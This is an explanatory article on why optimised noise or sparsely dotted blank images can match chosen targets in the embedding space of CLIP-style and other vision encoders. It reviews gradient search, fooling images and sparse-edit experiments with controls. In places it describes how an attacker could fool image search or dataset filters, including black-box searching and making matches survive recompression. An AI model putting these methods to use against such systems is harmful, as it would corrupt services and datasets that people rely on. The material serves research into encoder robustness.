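# Why a noise image can match a real image in the embedding space of CLIP-style vision encoders

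## What the encoder does, and what counts as close

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its embedding. Software compares images by comparing their embeddings. Two photographs of spaniels should have similar embeddings, while photographs of a spaniel and a bus should have dissimilar ones. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, is the best-known encoder of this kind and has many open reproductions and descendants. The comparison works well on ordinary photographs, but a computer search over pixel values can produce an image that looks like coloured static to a person and has nearly the same embedding as a photograph chosen in advance. Researchers have not settled why. The competing explanations depend on what the encoder computes, what its training left unconstrained, and how one measures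 closeness.

### From pixels to a point on a sphere

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that share one embedding space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) trained the two together so that a photograph and its caption end up close to each other in that space. They built image encoders of two designs, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The vision transformer has since become the usual choice.

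Its input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network cuts the image into square patches. In the model named ViT-B/16 each patch is 16 pixels wide, so there are 196 of them, and a linear map turns the 768 numbers of each patch into a vector. The network adds a code for the patch's position and puts one extra vector into the row, the class token, which belongs to no patch. The row then passes through a stack of layers whose main operation is self-attention. In each layer every vector yields a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each through multiplication by a learned matrix. In the description that Salman, Shams and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*, give, the weight of position $j$ in the update of position $i$ is

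$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{m}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the length of the query vector, and the update itself is a sum of all the values under those weights. Any patch can therefore affect the class token within a single layer, wherever in the picture it sits.

After the last layer, the encoder keeps the class token. A final linear projection then maps it into the joint space, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes. That space has 512 dimensions in ViT-B/16, 768 in the larger ViT-L/14 and 1,024 in the model that Salman and colleagues examined. The encoder then divides the vector by its length. This puts every embedding on a sphere of radius 1, so only its direction matters.

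The text encoder is also a transformer. It takes a caption as a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments), keeps the output vector at the end-of-text token, projects that vector into the same space as the image embeddings, and scales it to length 1.

### What the training rewards

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet and fed them to the two encoders in batches of 32,768. For a batch of $N$ pairs, write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $y_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$. Training computes all $N \times N$ dot products and minimises a contrastive loss. In the notation of Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, the image-to-text half of it is

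$$L_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}.$$

The other half sums over images instead of captions in the denominator, which trains the model to match each caption to its own image. The full loss is the average of the two halves. Training also adjusts the temperature $\tau$, which ended at 1/100 in CLIP.

The fraction is the probability assigned to the true caption of image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The loss falls when the dot product of a true pair rises or those of the false pairs fall. At a temperature of 1/100, small differences in dot product have a large effect on the probabilities. If one caption's dot product with the image is 0.05 higher than another's, its probability is about 148 times as high. If 32,767 false captions all have the same dot product, the true caption needs one only slightly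 more than 0.10 higher to get half of the total probability.

Adding the same constant to every dot product in the batch doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. The loss therefore does not itself tie unrelated pairs to a dot product of zero. It also doesn't depend on the length of a vector before scaling. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) prove this in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* and also checked it numerically. When they multiplied each embedding in a batch by its own random factor, the loss stayed at 35.766749, to the last digit they printed.

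The loss has no term for noise. Every $x_i$ comes from an image that somebody put on the web, every $y_j$ comes from the text that went with it, and the only augmentation Radford and colleagues used was a random square crop. Training therefore never explicitly pushes static away from "spaniel". The encoder also scales every output to length 1, so it cannot return a zero vector for static, which lands somewhere on the unit sphere like any other image. "Real images" describes a web crawl only loosely. In LAION, a public collection of web images with their texts, the images most active in the directions that *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) classes as noise are mostly placeholders for unavailable images. Still, the position of a random-pixel image is a by-product of weights that were fitted to other data.

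### Why a raw cosine needs a baseline

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Embeddings have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product. The squared distance between two embeddings equals 2 − 2 cos, so a search that reduces the distance also raises the cosine.

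In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√512, about 0.044. To see why, we can rotate the axes so that the fixed direction is the first axis, which makes the cosine the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of its 512 coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/512. *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (2024) gives the same argument for CLIP, that a random Gaussian vector is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to an embedding. On this scale, a cosine of 0.3 is almost seven standard deviations above the mean and would look like overwhelming evidence of shared content.

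That scale is wrong for actual embeddings. *Debiased Orthogonal Boundary-Driven Efficient Noise Mitigation* (2024) warns that near-perpendicularity need not carry over to a trained joint space, and for unrelated photographs it does not. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 photographs and captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and computed the cosine of every possible pair. Pairs of photographs averaged 0.47 with CLIP's vision transformer, and pairs of captions averaged 0.51 with its text encoder. Even the least similar pairs had cosines above zero. Some of this similarity is present before training, since a ResNet (a common convolutional network) with random weights gave an average of 0.99.

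Measurements by Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, account for the trained encoder's figure almost exactly. They found that, before scaling to length 1, image embeddings lie on a thin, uneven shell centred well away from the origin. The centre's distance from the origin is 0.94 times the shell's typical radius. Captions have their own shell, for which the ratio is 1.03. The embeddings of two unrelated images share little besides the centre vector, so their cosine should be near 0.94²/(1 + 0.94²) ≈ 0.47. The same calculation for captions gives 0.51.

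The shell is also far from round. In ViT-L/14, Ahnouch and Elaachak found that 95 of the 768 directions account for 66 per cent of the variation around the centre, compared with 12 per cent if it were spread evenly. Chance similarities therefore vary more than the random-direction formula predicts. Even with the centre subtracted, these percentages imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 or more for chance similarities, compared with 0.036 for an even spread.

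Cosines are lower between an image and a text than between two images, because images and texts occupy separate regions of the joint space (the modality gap). *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports cosines of 0.70 to 0.90 between pairs of prompts and much lower ones between prompts and images, with no comparable drop in classification accuracy. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) compares photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, with prompts of the form "a photo of a" plus the class name. On OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, a photograph averages 0.267 with the prompt for its own class, and a plain white canvas averages 0.176. A cosine of 0.27 is therefore a good match between a photograph and a text, but between two photographs it suggests that they have less in common than most pairs.

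One remedy is to give each item its own baseline. Levi and Gilboa define an item's conformity as its average cosine with everything else in a reference set, and they show that the cosine with the set's mean vector is an excellent stand-in for it. Retrieval rank is the other common remedy. Fix a bank of target embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_N$ and sort them by similarity to the image $x$. The rank of the intended target $t_i$ is

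$$r_i(x) = 1 + \#\{\, j \neq i : \cos(f(x), t_j) > \cos(f(x), t_i) \,\},$$

where $f$ is the encoder. Anything that lifts all the cosines together leaves the rank alone. Against a bank of 1,000, any one image has an average rank of 500.5 over all the targets (barring ties), because it ranks one target first, one second and so on down. A blank canvas cannot do well merely by being mildly similar to everything.

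Rank also has faults. A first-place rank may reflect a lead of only a few thousandths in cosine similarity, and first place is easier to reach against 999 unrelated classes than against near-duplicates of the target. A claim of a match therefore needs both rank and cosine, as Gupta and colleagues report.

### Sampled noise and optimised noise

"Noise" here refers to two kinds of image. Sampled noise is the unaltered output of a random-number generator. An optimised noise image also looks like noise, but a search has changed its pixels step by step to bring its embedding near a target.

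Randomly sampled noise scores low against text in CLIP's embedding space. Gupta and colleagues put images of dense random pixels through OpenCLIP and found an average cosine of 0.156 with the ImageNet class prompts and 0.099 with captions from Flickr30k, a set of photographs with five captions each. Both values are below those of the white canvas and far below those of matching photographs, which average 0.267 with the prompts and 0.340 with the captions. On DINOv3, an encoder from Meta that needs no text, the average cosine between random pixels and the class averages was −0.002. The positive baseline for noise is thus a feature of CLIP's space and does not appear in every encoder.

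Liang and colleagues found that the embeddings still lie in a narrow cone, with an average cosine similarity well above zero, when the inputs are Gaussian noise instead of photographs. It is still an open question whether the embeddings inside that cone are biased towards particular concepts.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, tested whether ViT-L/14 embeddings have preferred directions. They extracted the main directions of variation from the embeddings, then compared the data with copies in which each embedding was randomly rotated, which destroys any preferred direction. The difference was clear for ImageNet photographs. For white-noise images it was not significant on either of their two statistics (p = 0.62 and p = 0.81), and random vectors gave similar results (p = 0.55 and p = 0.60). When plotted without the component for the mean, the noise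 embeddings form a featureless round cloud, while the photograph embeddings form streaks.

That is decent evidence, though not proof, that sampled noise does not favour some concepts over others. The p-values for noise images were lower when Zhao and colleagues kept fewer directions, so the strongest directions may have a little structure. Their method also puts all directions on an equal scale first, so it cannot measure how wide the cloud is. *Neural Encoding for Image Recall* (2024) reports a consistent finding for textures, which CLIP groups together and apart from natural scenes, while the older network AlexNet mixes the two. Textures are not noise, but they also lack objects for a caption to name.

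A picture of random pixels gets an embedding that is mildly similar to every text and specific to none. It would almost never match a chosen photograph by chance, so a matching noise image has to be found by search. If embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere in 512 dimensions, the chance that a random one reached a cosine of 0.9 with a given target would be below one in 10¹⁸⁰. Real embeddings cluster together, so this figure only illustrates the scale of the problem.

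### The question and four candidate answers

Given a trained encoder $f$ and a photograph $p$, an image $x$ matches $p$ if its cosine with $p$ under $f$ is at least as high as that between two photographs of the same kind of thing, and if it ranks $p$ above the other targets in a bank. The questions are why an optimised image that people see as noise can meet both conditions, and why a simple search can find one. Salman and colleagues provide a baseline for the cosine by plotting the values for pairs of photographs from the same class beside those for pairs from different classes. Where the target is a caption, even true matches have modest cosines, so the rank is more important for judging a match.

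The answer matters in practice because image search, dataset filtering and deduplication often treat close embeddings as proof of similar content. Such systems accept an image with the right embedding as a match, regardless of what it shows. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that OpenAI's CLIP models filtered the two billion pairs of LAION-2B.

There are four possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The simplest is that the encoder reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 or 1,024 numbers, so a vast number of different images get nearly the same embedding, and most of them need not look like anything. The second is that real images and captions fill only a small part of the joint space, and training never constrained where other inputs land. The third is that the encoder relies on non-robust features, which predict content in real photographs but are so faint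 that small pixel changes can create them without drawing the object. The fourth is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly, so many weak, unrelated activations can add up to the target's embedding.

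## Gradient search from random pixels to a target embedding

The search for a matching noise image uses gradient descent, as neural network training does, but it keeps the encoder's weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels until its embedding is close to a target. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) is an early systematic study of this procedure on vision transformers, including CLIP's.

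### The search loop

Write the encoder as a function $f$ from pixel values to embedding numbers. In the main model of that study there are 150,528 pixel values and 1,024 embedding numbers. The search needs a starting image $x_0$, which can be a photograph, a blank canvas or random pixels. It also needs a target embedding $t$, which the program computes once from the target image. The loss for the current image $x$ is half the squared distance between the two embeddings:

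$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x) - t \rVert^2 .$$

For embeddings of length 1 this is the same as 1 − cos, so a cosine of 0.98 corresponds to a loss of 0.02.

The program then computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value rose slightly. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla L(x) = J(x)^{\mathsf T}\,\bigl(f(x) - t\bigr).$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of the slopes with one row per embedding number and one column per pixel value. The term in brackets is the remaining error. A pixel's entry in the gradient is the sum of slope times error over all 1,024 embedding numbers. If brightening a pixel mostly raises the embedding numbers that are too low and lowers those that are too high, its entry is negative and the search brightens it. The full Jacobian has about 154 million entries, but backpropagation (the routine that computes gradients in training) gives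 the product directly, without writing out the matrix.

Every pixel then takes a small step against its slope,

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\nabla L(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The program runs the encoder on the new image and repeats. Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, a later paper from the same group, give the stopping rule: the loop ends when the distance to the target falls below a threshold or when the number of steps reaches a maximum. They also add a limit on visible damage. If a step moves any pixel value more than a set amount $\epsilon$ from its original value, the program clips it back to the limit.

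To first order, one step changes the embedding by $-\eta\, J J^{\mathsf T}(f(x) - t)$. The matrix $J J^{\mathsf T}$ has no negative eigenvalues, so a sufficiently small step lowers the loss unless $J^{\mathsf T}(f(x) - t)$ is zero. In that case, no small change to any pixel lowers the loss. Salman and colleagues report that the plain gradient worked in every case they tried, so such points seem to be rare.

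### Matches on ImageBind and other encoders

The main test used ImageBind, a model from Meta that puts images, text and other kinds of data into one embedding space. Its image encoder is a ViT-H with 630 million parameters, taken from OpenCLIP. The test matched pairs of photographs from ImageNet, MS-COCO and Google's Open Images. A typical run took about 25,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, or about 3,000 at 0.09, and the resulting pictures were not noticeably different.

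Salman and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the encoder being nearly linear over short distances, but that can only be part of the reason. If the encoder were exactly linear and the search did not overshoot, a learning rate 90 times as high would reduce the number of steps by a factor of about 90, to fewer than 300. The actual reduction was about eightfold. Either the slopes change considerably during the search or the larger steps overshoot in the steepest directions.

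They plot the cosine with the target as it climbs during a run but don't state its final value in the text. In a companion study by Salman and colleagues, a typical run on ImageBind reached a cosine of 0.98 while the average pixel changed by less than 0.03. Unrelated photographs average 0.47 in CLIP, so 0.98 is a very close match. The companion study was also much larger. It matched each of the 13,394 photographs in Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, to each of the other nine classes, for a total of 120,546 searches. The target for a class was the embedding of the photograph nearest to the class average. Every search succeeded with a small average pixel change.

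The 2024 work also repeats the experiment on CLIP's own ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and on five vision transformers from outside the CLIP family: BEiT, Swin, DeiT, ViTMAE and ViTMSN. None of those five learned from captions (BEiT and ViTMAE, for example, learned by filling in hidden parts of images), so matching doesn't depend on an embedding space shared with text. These repeats are weaker evidence than the Imagenette run because the work gives only example images and low-dimensional projections of the embeddings for them, not success rates.

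Salman and colleagues give the least documentation for the search that starts from random pixels. They describe it in an appendix, and their reason for including it is that random images are typical of the space of all possible inputs. They state that the procedure matches a target from such a start, and they show the random image, the final image and the target side by side, but they give no cosine, retrieval rank or number of steps. This alone would be weak evidence that noise can match a photograph, but other groups have found much the same. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) describes direct pixel search on CLIP as typically reaching an almost perfect match with an image that looks like meaningless noise.

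### The starting picture survives

When the search starts from a photograph of a cat, the result still looks like that cat to a person. Salman and colleagues show pictures of the same cat that ImageBind classifies as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra, after the search matched each picture's embedding to that of a photograph of one of those things.

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, measured how much a photograph changes when it is matched to a text. They used 992 short toxic comments as targets and, in further tests, longer ones. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio between the original and the matched image, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, was 43 to 47 decibels. At 43 decibels, the root-mean-square change is 0.7 per cent of the brightness range, or about two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Structural similarity, a score that is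 1 for identical images, was at least 0.98. Matching a text took about 40,000 steps at the low learning rate and 8,000 at the high one, longer than matching a photograph. All 992 short comments met the group's criterion for success, which requires ImageBind to rank the intended comment first for the altered image but sets no minimum cosine similarity.

Because the search changes the pixels only slightly, the result still looks like the starting image, whether that was a cat or static. A search that starts from random pixels therefore ends with an image that looks like noise. It remains to be explained why such a small change is enough to reach an unrelated target.

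The direction of a pixel change matters far more than its size. In the Imagenette study, Salman and colleagues added Gaussian noise to one photograph from each of the ten classes, 100 times each, and ImageBind classified every copy correctly up to a standard deviation of 0.3. Noise of that strength changes the average pixel by about 0.24, at least eight times as much as the search does. Measurements of the Jacobian in the first 2024 paper are consistent with this. When Salman and colleagues gradually blended one photograph into its matched version, the embedding moved from the old position to the new one at a roughly even rate, so the match does not depend on a sudden jump.

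When the search starts from a plain canvas, any pattern in the result comes from the search itself and depends on how the search represents the image. Fort and Whitaker represented the image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels and adjusted all the layers together, with small random shifts and added noise. On the same CLIP models, this produced recognisable volcanoes and street scenes instead of noise. A natural-looking image and one that looks like noise can therefore have nearly the same embedding.

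### Fooling images and matched representations

Researchers knew well before CLIP that neural networks could classify static as an object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) called such pictures fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used simulated evolution to find fooling images for classifiers, which give a probability for each class on a fixed list. Their program started from random pixels, mutated them at random, and kept a mutant whenever it beat the best score so far for any class. On LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced unrecognisable images that the network classified as each digit with at least 99.99 per cent confidence.

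AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, was harder to fool in this way. After 20,000 generations, evolution from random pixels had reached 99 per cent confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence was 21.59 per cent. Evolving regular patterns drawn by a small formula-like network worked better, reaching a median of 88.11 per cent in 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent, which follows the slope of the class probability, reached 99.99 per cent starting near the average ImageNet image, and the resulting images were mostly unrecognisable.

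Nguyen and colleagues proposed that a classifier divides the space of possible images among its classes, so the region it assigns to "lion" can be far larger than the part that lion photographs occupy. The classifier labels an image deep inside that region "lion" with high confidence, even if the image barely resembles one. This is an early form of the argument that training doesn't determine how a model treats unfamiliar inputs. They tested the proposal by retraining networks with fooling images as an extra class. For AlexNet and one family of images, retraining lowered the median confidence that new images could reach from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. For LeNet, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference.

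An embedding is a much stricter target than a class probability, since very different internal activity can give the same probability. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered a source photograph so that its activations in a chosen layer approached those of a second photograph, the guide, without changing any colour value by more than 10 levels out of 255. For 100 random pairs, they targeted a late layer of 4,096 numbers in CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The network then assigned the guide's class to 95 of the altered images and the source's class to none. The researchers could see no trace of the guide in the altered images, and little structure in the differences from the source.

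They also tested whether a single linear approximation could account for the effect, by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the source image and finding the best change under the same pixel limit. The resulting images stayed at least 80 per cent of the original distance from the guide, while the full search cut the distance to half or less in most layers. At least on that network, then, the search has to recompute the gradient as it goes.

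A further test used CaffeNet with random weights. With the 10-level limit, the search ended at an average of 12 per cent of the original distance in both the trained network and a version with random orthonormal weights, and at 26 per cent in a version with ordinary random weights. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be partly responsible. If so, non-robust features that a network learns from data can't be the whole explanation. However, the comparison has a weakness. Untrained networks can place all images very close together, so there may be little distance to cover. In an untrained ResNet, for example, the average cosine between images was 0.99.

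Some of their searches failed. With low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, they sometimes had to relax the limit until traces of the guide became visible. The search also often stalled on the 4,096-number layer of a network retrained to recognise photographic styles.

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) then used essentially the loop described above. It computed a Euclidean loss on the activations of a chosen layer, took the gradient with respect to the image, and repeated small steps. About eight years later, Salman, Shams and Liu extended the method by applying it to the embeddings of large vision transformers, starting from random pixels, and analyzing the Jacobian.

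### Results since 2024

Shams and colleagues repeated the search on photographs of the retina, using a medical vision transformer whose embeddings have 384 numbers. After matching, the altered images had an average cosine with their targets of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.77 on another, while their average cosine with the original images was 0.34 and 0.37. On the first dataset, the classifier's accuracy fell from 81.3 per cent to about 6 per cent. The classifier assigned the altered images to the target's class only about three-quarters of the time, which Shams and colleagues attribute mainly to the classifier's own errors. Incomplete matching may also contribute, since the cosines with the targets are well below the 0.98 on ImageBind.

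*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that searching for an image with a given CLIP embedding produces uninterpretable pictures with the ordinary model and recognisable ones with a robust encoder. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) describes a search that started from AI-generated pictures and pushed them along the main directions of variation in CLIP's space. Their embeddings changed a lot, but the pictures stayed almost indistinguishable from the originals. The search included a penalty on isolated, pixel-level noise, which suggests that other kinds of small change also work. It covered only a subset of the images because it required so much computation. The effect also occurs in the newer encoder DINOv3, where the sparse-edit search in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*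 (2026) started from a blank canvas and matched class averages.

### Whether the matches show that embeddings lack meaning

Salman and colleagues conclude that the embeddings have fundamentally limited meaning and advise against using such models in critical applications until someone solves the problem. Their Imagenette results seem to support this strongly. ImageBind classified 99.38 per cent of the original photographs correctly and none of the matched versions.

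The accuracy of zero means that the search always worked, because it built each matched image so that its embedding would belong to another class. Salman and colleagues call this a systematic evaluation, and the first paper defends such tests by arguing that even the largest dataset covers the space of possible images very sparsely. That is correct, but the searched images are also a tiny part of that space, and the search selected them for being misclassified. They don't show how the encoder treats unaltered photographs. For those, the relevant figure is 99.38 per cent, at least on ten easily distinguished classes.

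The claim that embeddings carry meaning can be read as saying that photographs of similar things get similar embeddings, or that two images with similar embeddings must show similar things. The matching experiments don't contradict the first reading, but they refute the second wherever someone can choose the pixels, such as in an image search that accepts files from strangers.

Noise tests on the matched images also count against the broad conclusion. Salman and colleagues added Gaussian noise to parachute photographs that they had matched to other classes. At a standard deviation of 0.02 the images kept the class of their target, but at 0.03 most went back to "parachute". Unaltered photographs kept their class up to 0.3. The match therefore holds only in a small neighbourhood, and the encoder still responds to the parachute almost everywhere around it. The group used this to build a detector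 that adds noise to an image and flags it if the predicted class changes. On Imagenette it was right every time at the noise levels they tested between 0.04 and 0.3. An attacker who knew of the detector could try to search for images that keep their match under noise. The test also doesn't carry over directly to an image that started as random pixels, because such an image has no original class to return to.

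Their case is stronger for software that receives only the embedding, because it cannot check the pixels, so even good software inherits the match. A cosine of 0.98 leaves a distance of 0.2 between the two embeddings, which a later classifier could in principle detect. But Sabour and colleagues found, by two measures, that the altered images' activations did not stand out from those of natural photographs near the guide. On CaffeNet, 71 per cent of the altered images had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide.

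## Sparse edits to a blank image: an experiment with controls

Gradient search needs access to the encoder's weights and adjusts almost every pixel. A much cruder search can also work. In *SPOOK* (also indexed as *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*), Gupta and colleagues started from a plain white canvas and changed fewer than one colour value in 100, using only the similarity score. The results look like white paper with a few coloured dots. On OpenCLIP, most of them match a chosen caption better than any of 999 others. The group then ran controls to find out what the effect depends on.

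### The procedure

The program edits the image's 150,528 colour values, or channels, one at a time. It first computes the cosine between the white canvas's embedding and the target embedding. It then picks a channel at random, gives it a random value between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness), and runs the encoder again. It keeps the edit if the cosine rises and otherwise restores the old value. It makes 50,000 proposals per target, enough to try about 28 per cent of the channels at least once. Every channel in a white image is at full brightness, so each edit darkens one colour at one pixel and leaves a tinted dot.

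In the main run on OpenCLIP, the program kept about 440 edits per target, fewer than 1 in 100 proposals. The search uses no gradients or weights, so it could also run against a service that returned only similarity scores.

The method comes from *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025), an earlier study of image classifiers in which the program raised the probability of one class. The later study replaces that probability with the cosine to one target in a bank of 1,000. The program uses the other 999 targets only after the search, when it sorts the bank, so the search doesn't directly reward a high rank.

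Gupta and colleagues used three banks of target embeddings. The first holds OpenCLIP's text embeddings of the 1,000 ImageNet class prompts. For the second, they sampled 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k and averaged the text embeddings of each photograph's five captions. The third is for DINOv3. Because DINOv3 has no text encoder in this experiment, each target is the average embedding of 50 ImageNet photographs of one class. All three experiments used ViT-B/16 encoders and five random seeds. A run over 1,000 targets took between 2.3 and 3.2 hours on a single Nvidia H200 GPU.

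### Results on captions and class averages

| Encoder and target | Cosine, white canvas | Cosine, edited canvas | Cosine, real photographs | Target ranked first | Target in top five | Channels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ImageNet class prompts | 0.176 | 0.331 | 0.267 | 94.1% | 98.5% | 0.29% |
| OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | 0.177 | 0.351 | 0.340 | 87.6% | 95.8% | 0.28% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet class averages | −0.036 | 0.537 | 0.580 | 85.8% | 94.9% | 0.61% |

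The cosines and edit percentages in the table are means. On OpenCLIP, the edited canvases ended up closer to their class prompts than real photographs of the same classes are on average. The success rates rose quickly during the search and then levelled off.

The comparison with photographs favors the edited canvas, because the search chose every edit for its effect on the cosine and the photographs weren't chosen that way. A photograph also shows surroundings that a prompt such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel" doesn't mention, and these may move its embedding away from the prompt's. The Flickr30k results fit that explanation. Those captions describe the scene in a particular photograph, and the edited canvas leads by only 0.011 on them, compared with 0.065 on the class prompts.

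On DINOv3 the results varied more between targets. The edited canvases had a median cosine of 0.637, against 0.610 for photographs, but a minority of poor results pulled their mean below that of the photographs. The intended target had a median rank of 1 and a mean rank of 8.5.

### Cosines as angles

The cosines are easier to judge as angles. On OpenCLIP, the white canvas lies about 80° from a class prompt, a photograph of the class about 74.5°, and the edited canvas about 71°. These are all large angles, since two unrelated directions would be at 90°. The 440 edits narrow the angle by only about 9°, but a photograph of the right class is only about 5.5° closer to the prompt than the white canvas is. Because of the modality gap, "close to a caption" only means closer than other images get. By comparison, gradient search on ImageBind reached a cosine of 0.98 between two images, which is an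 angle of about 11°.

Gupta and colleagues also tried image embeddings as targets on OpenCLIP. With ImageNet, the edited canvas reached a mean cosine of 0.623, an angle of about 51°. Although this angle is much smaller than 71°, the intended target came first only 27.8 per cent of the time, and its median rank was 18. With individual Flickr30k photographs, the mean cosine was 0.529 (58°), and the target came first 41.2 per cent of the time.

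This is because even unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. In the original CLIP, unrelated photographs have an average cosine of 0.47, which is an angle of 62°, so an angle of 58° to one photograph is unremarkable. An edit that moves the canvas towards one photograph also tends to move it towards many others. *Reevaluating the Intra Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) notes concerns that cosines between images may not reflect true similarity, because CLIP is trained only on image–text pairs. Most of these canvases don't match a photograph when judged by rank in any case. The sparse-edit results on CLIP are strong evidence for matching captions, which are easier targets, but much weaker evidence for matching photographs.

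Some of the shortfall arises because the single-target search doesn't find the best match available on a white canvas. In a further test, the search optimized the average of two cosines, one with the caption and one with the image. On ImageNet that average reached 0.507, so the two cosines summed to about 1.01. The cosines from the separate searches, 0.331 and 0.623, summed to about 0.95. At least one of the two must therefore have been higher, on average, in the joint search than when it was optimized alone. Flickr30k shows the same pattern, with sums of 0.96 for the joint search and 0.88 for the separate ones.

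The joint search also ranked the intended target better than the image-only search did. The target came first 74.0 per cent of the time on ImageNet and 86.2 per cent on Flickr30k. The Flickr30k rate was nearly as high as with captions alone.

### Random dots, other encoders and altered copies

To test whether any white canvas with dots would score well, Gupta and colleagues gave each target a second canvas with the same number of edits, at random places and with random values. On OpenCLIP, these canvases had an average cosine of 0.138 with the class prompts, lower than that of the untouched white canvas. The intended prompt ranked first 0.1 per cent of the time, which is the chance rate for 1,000 targets. The median rank was close to 500 in all three experiments. Random dots thus move the canvas away from the captions, and the search has to find the few that move it closer.

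The effect also appeared in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, which has different weights and cuts the image into patches twice as wide. The rate of first places was 91.3 per cent on ImageNet and 80.5 per cent on Flickr30k.

But an image optimised for one encoder rarely works on another. ViT-B/32 ranked the intended class first only 1.1 per cent of the time on canvases optimised for ViT-B/16, and the rate in the other direction was 0.4 per cent. Between OpenCLIP and DINOv3, the rates were 0.6 per cent one way and 0.2 per cent the other. These results rule out the idea that the dots form a faint picture of the object that any good encoder would recognise.

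Some of the signal carries over weakly from ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/32, where the median rank of the intended class was 176, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Transfers between OpenCLIP and DINOv3 gave median ranks of 386 and 449, much closer to chance. In any case, an attacker would only need to match the one encoder that a search engine or dataset filter uses.

Small changes to the finished image also destroy most matches. The group tested this on 64 targets from each experiment, still ranking them against all 1,000. The percentages below are the share of targets that ranked first.

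| Change to the edited canvas | OpenCLIP, class prompts | OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | DINOv3, class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 14.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Centre crop to 90% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Centre crop to 80% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Slight blur | 18.8% | 3.1% | 15.6% |
| Shrink to 112 pixels and enlarge | 14.1% | 1.6% | 9.4% |

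With only 64 targets, one image changes a percentage by 1.6 points, so the small differences between rows mean little. The overall drop is far too large to be due to sampling chance. A match based on the overall colour or rough layout of the canvas should survive a slight blur. Most of these matches don't, so they must depend on exact values at exact positions.

After JPEG compression, the edited images kept about a third of their gain in mean cosine over the white canvas on OpenCLIP with class prompts, with a mean cosine of 0.230 and a median rank of 23. On DINOv3, the cosine fell back to the level of a blank canvas.

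These images would seldom work against a service that recompresses or resizes every upload. Such a service may still be vulnerable, because the search didn't select for edits that survive compression. An attacker could compress each candidate image before scoring it and keep only the edits that still improve the score.

In the last of these tests, Gupta and colleagues blended the white canvas with the edited one in gradually changing proportions, then did the same with the edited canvas and a real photograph of the target. Similarity to the target rose throughout the first series of blends, but in the second it often dropped sharply, below the level of both images. It recovered only when the photograph made up most of the blend. They conclude that the dots and the photograph produce their similarity to the target in different ways.

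The dip counts against the idea that the edited canvas is simply a weak version of the photograph. If it were, adding more of the photograph should have raised the similarity steadily or at least preserved it. The dip is weaker evidence about whether the encoder arrives at similar embeddings for the two images by different routes. Halfway along, the dots have half their contrast and lie over a washed-out photograph, and either change alone could lower the score. A blend of two ordinary photographs of the same breed might also score poorly, in which case the dip isn't peculiar to artificial images. Testing such blends would make the argument much stronger.

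### Why the search fails on dense noise

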